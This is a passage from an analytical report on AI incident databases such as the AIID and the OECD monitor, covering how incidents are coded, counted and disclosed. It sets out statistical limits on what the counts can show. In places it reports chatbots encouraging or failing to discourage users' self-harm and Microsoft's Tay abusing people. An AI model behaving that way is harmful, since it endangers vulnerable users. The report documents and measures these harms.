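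Mylius estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Some ratings were much further off, sometimes because the articles were sparse or inconsistent. Mylius does not say how many incidents the checks covered and asks readers to treat trends in the data as illustrative.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a more careful but very small test. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently coded ten incidents, using the same instructions as the models and only the reports in the AIID. MIT measured their agreement with a statistic that gives large disagreements more weight than small ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their agreement was 0.31 on the severity of harm, across 100 ratings, and 0.56 on the risk level under the EU AI Act, across ten ratings.

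The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on one answer for each question. MIT compared eight language models' answers with these. Several models matched or beat the reviewers' agreement with each other on severity, broad type of risk, and cause (who caused the harm, whether they intended it, and when it arose). Four models did worse than chance on the EU risk level. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the models' reasoning and proposed five clarifications to the instructions, after which it matched or beat the reviewers' agreement on all five sets of questions.

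MIT concludes that the models are about as accurate as the human baseline. This is encouraging for routine coding, but the baseline is only 0.31, so a model can beat it and still often be wrong. The comparison also favours the models a little, because they were scored against an answer that two people had already discussed, while each reviewer was scored against another person's first attempt. MIT also improved the instructions using the same ten incidents it used for the final score, so it plans to set aside other incidents for a later check.

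Opus 4.6 gave the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time, which makes the codes more stable but not necessarily more correct. Better models should follow the definitions more closely, but they can't find facts that are missing from the articles, and somebody still has to choose a definition when two experts read "severe" differently. The AIID at least discloses where these codes come from, labeling the MIT codes "Machine-Classified" on its page for *Incident 283*, about Facebook flagging parts of the Declaration of Independence as hate speech.

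### Who answers for the harm

Richards and colleagues examined 962 incidents and found no sign that knowing who built and ran a system makes it easier to hold someone to account. The developer and deployer were both on record in 71.5% of incidents, and in almost 45% they were the same organisation. Incidents with one organisation in both roles made up only 33% of the 48 with a tagged response. Incidents with neither party known made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of those with a response.

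About 80% of the incidents in which neither party was known involved deepfakes, and the responses came from people other than the culprits. After fake nude images of girls circulated at a New Jersey high school, the database tagged 21 responses, including actions by parents, the school, the police and lawmakers. Richards and colleagues suggest that people pushed for new laws because they could hold nobody responsible under existing ones.

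These percentages are weak evidence about accountability, because the groups are small (roughly 16 and 14 incidents) and 97% of the tagged reports did not meet the AIID's own definition of a response. The tags mostly show where editors noticed a public reaction. A safer conclusion is that companies have rarely explained themselves publicly in response to being named in the database, though editors may have missed some statements. Richards and colleagues also suggest that companies respond more seriously when they harm organisations than when they harm users. Microsoft wrote a blog post after its chatbot Tay abused people online, but opened an inquiry after harming an organisation. Their suggestion is plausible but based on very few cases.

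### What editors should write

In 2024 the AIID's core editing method did not explicitly address uncertainty, and Paeth and colleagues left the job to taxonomies such as GMF. Atherton and McGregor have since brought part of it into the ordinary record, mainly by matching the wording to the evidence:

| What the sources establish | What the editor writes |
|---|---|
| An allegation or pending lawsuit | "Allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly" |
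| A company admits the event but not wider wrongdoing | The event as fact, with caution about disputed causes or harm |
| A court or regulator finds a violation | The finding as fact, naming the body where useful |
| A settlement without an admission | The wrongdoing as still alleged |
| A dispute over whether AI made something | The judgement with its source, or "reportedly" |

Editors record the developer, who built the system, and the deployer, who chose or used it, in separate fields. The product goes in a third field. For the sepsis algorithm, this shows readers that a software company and a hospital were both involved, without the editor deciding how to divide the blame.

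Editors must not guess the developer from a tool's popularity, the visual style of its output or a law firm's list of clients. If they know only a role, they enter a class such as "scammers", and if they don't know the role either, they leave out the name. They are also to remove the old "Unknown" tags. These rules make the records more informative, but anyone repeating the count by Richards and colleagues will have to treat "scammers" as an unidentified deployer, or the share of unknown culprits will seem to fall.

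Atherton and McGregor supply a sample note for cases where there is doubt about the AI itself. It attributes the claim of AI involvement to a source and adds that nobody has publicly identified the model or developer. A required field for AI involvement, with GMF's values "known" and "potential", would take editors little effort and would be easier to search than a note.

Sometimes the evidence that AI was involved is later discredited, for example because a forensic report turns out to be forged. Editors should then stop adding material or revise the record, and if no evidence remains, they may reclassify the incident or remove it. Removal keeps the collection accurate, but people who come across the original article would learn more from a record that explained why the claim was wrong.

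## What incident counts can show about AI harms

The number of chatbot incidents in the AIID could triple in a year because chatbots became more dangerous, but it could also triple while they became safer. This would happen if people used chatbots three times as much, each use was half as likely to cause harm, and journalists reported twice as large a share of the harms.

Mengesha and colleagues distinguish these three factors. They call the amount of use "exposure", meaning the opportunity for harm to occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. The editors' trouble with boundaries adds a fourth factor, the rule for what counts as one record, which decides whether the Dutch childcare benefits scandal adds one incident to the total or 26,000. As a formula:

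*incidents recorded = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × share of harms reported × records per reported harm*

An incident count is only the product of the factors in this formula. Harm per unit of exposure shows whether a technology is getting safer, but calculating it from a count requires evidence about all the other factors.

The share of harms reported can change a lot without anyone noticing. Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and pass it on. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit its definition of an incident. If half of the remaining harms got through each step, about 1.6% would reach the database. If 60% did, about 4.7% would reach it, and the count would roughly triple with no change in the harms themselves.

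The AI Incident Database is likely to record a chatbot that says something shocking to an American user, but unlikely to record a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English, because the lender may replace the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate harm from exposure for conversations in which US users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked in how many of these conversations a chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. They used language models to search the AIID and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor for matching incidents, and inspected the results themselves. The answer depends heavily on what they counted:

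| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID incidents | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| Harms within those incidents | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | over 5,000-fold |
| AIID incidents about individual people | 2 | 6 | 3-fold |
| Matching OECD incidents | 8 | 77 | almost 10-fold |
| Individual cases left after cleaning the OECD matches | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |
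| Estimated conversations about self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3-fold |

Both AIID matches from 2024 were individual suicides. Of the 12 from 2025, six concerned individuals, three were safety tests of chatbots, and three were composite narratives, which describe a pattern or many cases at once. Two of the composite narratives account for the very large jump in harms. One drew on an OpenAI statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking. Those users were in distress, but ChatGPT did not necessarily give them harmful replies, so the figure is closer to a measure of exposure than of harm.

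After Mengesha and colleagues removed composite narratives and duplicates, the OECD matches fell from 8 to 1 and from 77 to 3. Both databases show a threefold rise when only individuals are counted, but the numbers are so small that one more AIID case in 2024 would have cut the rise to twofold.

Under the Version 2 guide, an editor would normally file the safety tests and composite narratives as issues rather than incidents, which would reduce the AIID's 2025 count from 12 incidents to six. A researcher comparing 2025 with 2027 could therefore find a drop in incidents caused entirely by the new guide.

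Neither database could supply a realistic total, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated one from usage figures. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, scaled the number up to cover other chatbots, and assumed that 18% of users were in the US. This gave about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that percentage to every chatbot in every month, which produced the estimates of 4 million and 12 million conversations.

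To estimate harm, they used OpenAI's tests of its own models on "challenging" conversations about self-harm. They assumed that 60% of replies were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after the release of GPT-5, and 8% from October. Harm per conversation therefore fell from 0.60 in 2024 to 0.33 in 2025, or by about 44%. (The paper prints the division upside down, but its result is about right.)

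The 0.60 is an assumed share, and the fall to 0.33 comes entirely from OpenAI's tests of its newer models. If other companies' chatbots improved less than ChatGPT, the real fall was smaller. The test conversations were also difficult, so 60% probably overstates how often the older model failed in ordinary use.

The yearly totals also don't show that, on the same assumptions, harm would have climbed with usage until the summer of 2025 and then dropped sharply when the new models arrived. About 31,000 conversations a week would have gone badly in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%), and about 29,000 in December 2025 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). Mengesha and colleagues conclude that absolute harm is increasing, which is true of their yearly totals but not of the last months of 2025. They acknowledge that their method can't detect a reversal within a period.

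They classify the trend as "mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing while harm per exposure falls. They give this classification a weight of 58.6%, against 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating". They estimated the margins of error behind these weights roughly, but the weights fairly reflect how little anyone knows about the trend.

### Why one database has six times as many incidents

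Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor, compared with 1,460 incidents in the AIID. The OECD's system takes clusters of news articles from a commercial news platform and uses language models to identify which describe incidents. It processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so a story published a week after the first reports can become a second incident. A death, the lawsuit and the settlement could produce three entries in the OECD monitor, where the AIID would have one.

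Some of the gap surely reflects incidents that the AIID missed, because software scans far more news than the AIID's contributors can read. The OECD's count would be higher still if it included near harms, as the AIID's does. Li and colleagues left the monitor out of their study of generative AI, partly because no human reviews its entries.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined the AIID, the OECD monitor and AIAAIC. They removed OECD entries that reported no actual harm or had no real connection to AI, and used a language model to merge duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, fewer than the OECD monitor alone had listed months earlier.

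Their total also depends on how they handled uncertain matches. They told the model to keep records separate when unsure, to avoid losing an incident through a wrong merge, even if that left some duplicates. This is sensible for researchers who want to examine individual cases, but it raises the total. An insurer trying to avoid counting the same loss twice might reasonably merge uncertain matches instead.

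### Checking the count against California's crash reports

Self-driving cars are one of the few cases where the AIID can be compared with an official record. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the number of collisions each month with the number of self-driving incidents in the AIID.

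The correlation between the two series was only 0.123, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly and 0 that they had no linear relationship. Allowing for late news coverage raised it to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

Abraham and colleagues also used each series to sort the months into six phases of risk, such as "rapid expansion". The two series put 15.3% of months in the same phase, compared with 9.7% expected by chance, for a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of only 0.062. Agreement was impossible in more than half of the months, because the AIID had no incidents in them and the California series had at least one collision every month.

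The paper describes the overlap as 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but those dates span only 74 months. The percentages fit 85 months, so the start date is probably wrong. The error hardly matters, because a correlation of 0.123 is weak over either period.

A bigger problem is that the two series seem to cover different vehicles in different places, which may explain some of the mismatch. The AIID series includes Tesla's driver-assistance software, which needs a human to supervise it, and a case in which the navigation app Waze allegedly directed drivers towards wildfires. It also includes incidents outside California. Abraham and colleagues exclude Teslas and focus on California in a later part of the paper, but they describe no such filter for the correlation.

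Selective reporting still probably explains much of it. In October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and news coverage increased at the same time. Cruise's reported collisions fell almost to zero, while the AIID's self-driving incidents rose slightly over the next six months.

The study provides much less evidence about the editors' rules for deciding what counts as one incident. A collision has an obvious time and place, so two editors would usually agree that it is one incident. The rules should matter far more for disinformation campaigns or biased hiring software, but there are no official records of those to compare with the AIID. Checking whether each collision in California's files appears in the AIID would be a better test of reporting and would show which kinds of crash the press ignores.

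### Dividing incidents by use

Abraham and colleagues also calculated a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles by dividing 39 AIID incidents by the 23.4 million autonomous miles that companies drove in California between December 2020 and November 2024. They compare this with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers, but warn readers to be careful. The comparison is close to meaningless because the incidents come from several places and the miles only from California. The AIID also includes software faults that police would not record and leaves out crashes that journalists did not cover.

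*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) attempts a similar calculation for generative AI as a whole. Its incident index combines AIID records, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic on matters such as banned accounts. From 2023 to 2025, this index roughly doubled each year, while the paper's usage index, which includes active users and business spending, grew by about 350% a year. The ratio of incidents to usage therefore fell by more than 80%. Without the AIID data, it still fell by 69%.

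This is weak evidence that AI became safer to use. Trout and colleagues have only three yearly data points, and they suspect that journalists report a shrinking share of incidents as AI becomes routine, which would lower the ratio of recorded incidents to usage. Usage also rose 19-fold in two years, and the AIID's few editors could hardly have kept up if incidents had grown as fast, so the ratio was likely to fall even if AI got no safer.

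### What the records are good for

Many useful questions don't require knowing how common a harm is. A single well-documented incident is enough to show that a kind of harm happens outside the laboratory, and an engineer can then start working to prevent it.

Incident records are also useful for building taxonomies. Li and colleagues began with an existing list of engineering failures that left out problems with how people used the systems, so they added categories and ended with 41 types of harm and 14 types of failure. A taxonomy can be built from a biased sample, but the sample can't show that the taxonomy is complete. Li and colleagues warn that harms that build up over years, such as a loss of critical thinking, seldom appear as events.

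A count can also serve as a rough lower bound. Mengesha and colleagues call it a "hard" bound, reasoning that the true number of harms can't be smaller than the number recorded. That is too strong for a database that accepts unproven allegations and, in the chatbot example, turned composite narratives into thousands of harms. A defensible minimum would count each individual case once, leave out composite narratives, and state how many cases rest on an admission or official finding. The result will often be too low to be of much use. For chatbots and self-harm in 2025, it would be at most six in the AIID, compared with an estimate of 4 million conversations.

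In the Version 2 guide, Atherton and McGregor similarly tell researchers not to present counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure and an account of what the database misses. A company may have many incidents because it sells many products, or because editors once overused a tag. Merging two entries for the same company can change its total, so researchers should note the date they took the data. If a country has no incidents in the AIID, the most likely explanation may be that nobody submitted any, since the database is biased towards wealthy countries, famous companies and reporting in English.

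### How a blog post became a "study"

Newspapers don't always pass on such warnings. In 2026, Atherton wrote on the AIID's blog that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Abraham and colleagues recount that four days later the *Guardian* published an article headlined "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". They treat the episode as a sign of public demand for such statements and of the responsibility to get them right. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) lists the same article among the database's achievements, although McGregor also co-wrote the more cautious paper.

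The AIID has plenty of evidence that deepfakes cause harm. Abraham and colleagues found 296 deepfake incidents between March 2017 and September 2025, with a surge from 2023. But "industrial scale" is a claim about volume, and news reports can't show how many scams criminals attempt or how much money they steal.

Two papers with three authors in common disagree about the trend. Abraham and colleagues conclude that deepfake incidents of all kinds have been "endemic" since March 2022. They measure exposure by the number of stars that deepfake tools received on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, which is a poor measure of how many people use a tool to commit fraud. Mengesha and colleagues looked at deepfake scams and found that they could not classify the trend, because attackers don't announce their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. Their conclusion fits the available evidence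 better. The *Guardian*'s headline may well be true, but loss figures from banks and police would be much better evidence for it than incident records are.

### Why companies report so little

Companies know about many failures that never reach the press, but the law requires them to report little publicly. According to Mengesha and colleagues, as of May 2026 the EU AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of general-purpose models that it classes as a systemic risk to report them to the EU's AI Office. Nothing requires the authorities to combine or publish these reports.

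California's SB 53 applies to a handful of developers of the most advanced models and covers only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similarly narrow. Neither law requires public disclosure. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define the terms used for AI incidents and prepare for federal reporting.

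These laws may help regulators investigate particular cases, but they will do little to improve public counts. California's rules for self-driving cars are much more useful to researchers because they require companies to report both collisions and miles driven. If a law required companies to report only harms, people would still have to guess how much the systems were used.

Companies also rarely report AI incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. These filings must describe risks that matter to investors. The companies had reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%. In half of the cases, they had not disclosed even the general type of risk before the incident or in their next filing. The filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation.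 Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies leave out societal harms because they seldom cost the company money.

McGregor blames liability for companies' reluctance to share incidents. Someone who sues for damages has to establish a harm, and a company's own list of harms could be used as evidence. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. That verdict would give company lawyers good reason to discourage engineers from writing down what went wrong. The low rate of disclosure fits this explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that most incidents are too small to interest investors.

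But lawsuits also make incidents public. The OECD monitor's matches in the chatbot study included lawsuits over self-harm, and some of the conversations might never have become public without those lawsuits. Protecting companies from liability could therefore worsen the public record even as it improves the records available to engineers.

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn these into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. This could make products safer, but it would leave the public databases as incomplete as they are now. McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, because companies and agencies already share data about software flaws. That is probably the easiest place to begin, although a government database built this way would at first include many security incidents, such as hacked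 chatbots, and very few harms of other kinds, such as false accusations of benefit fraud against families.
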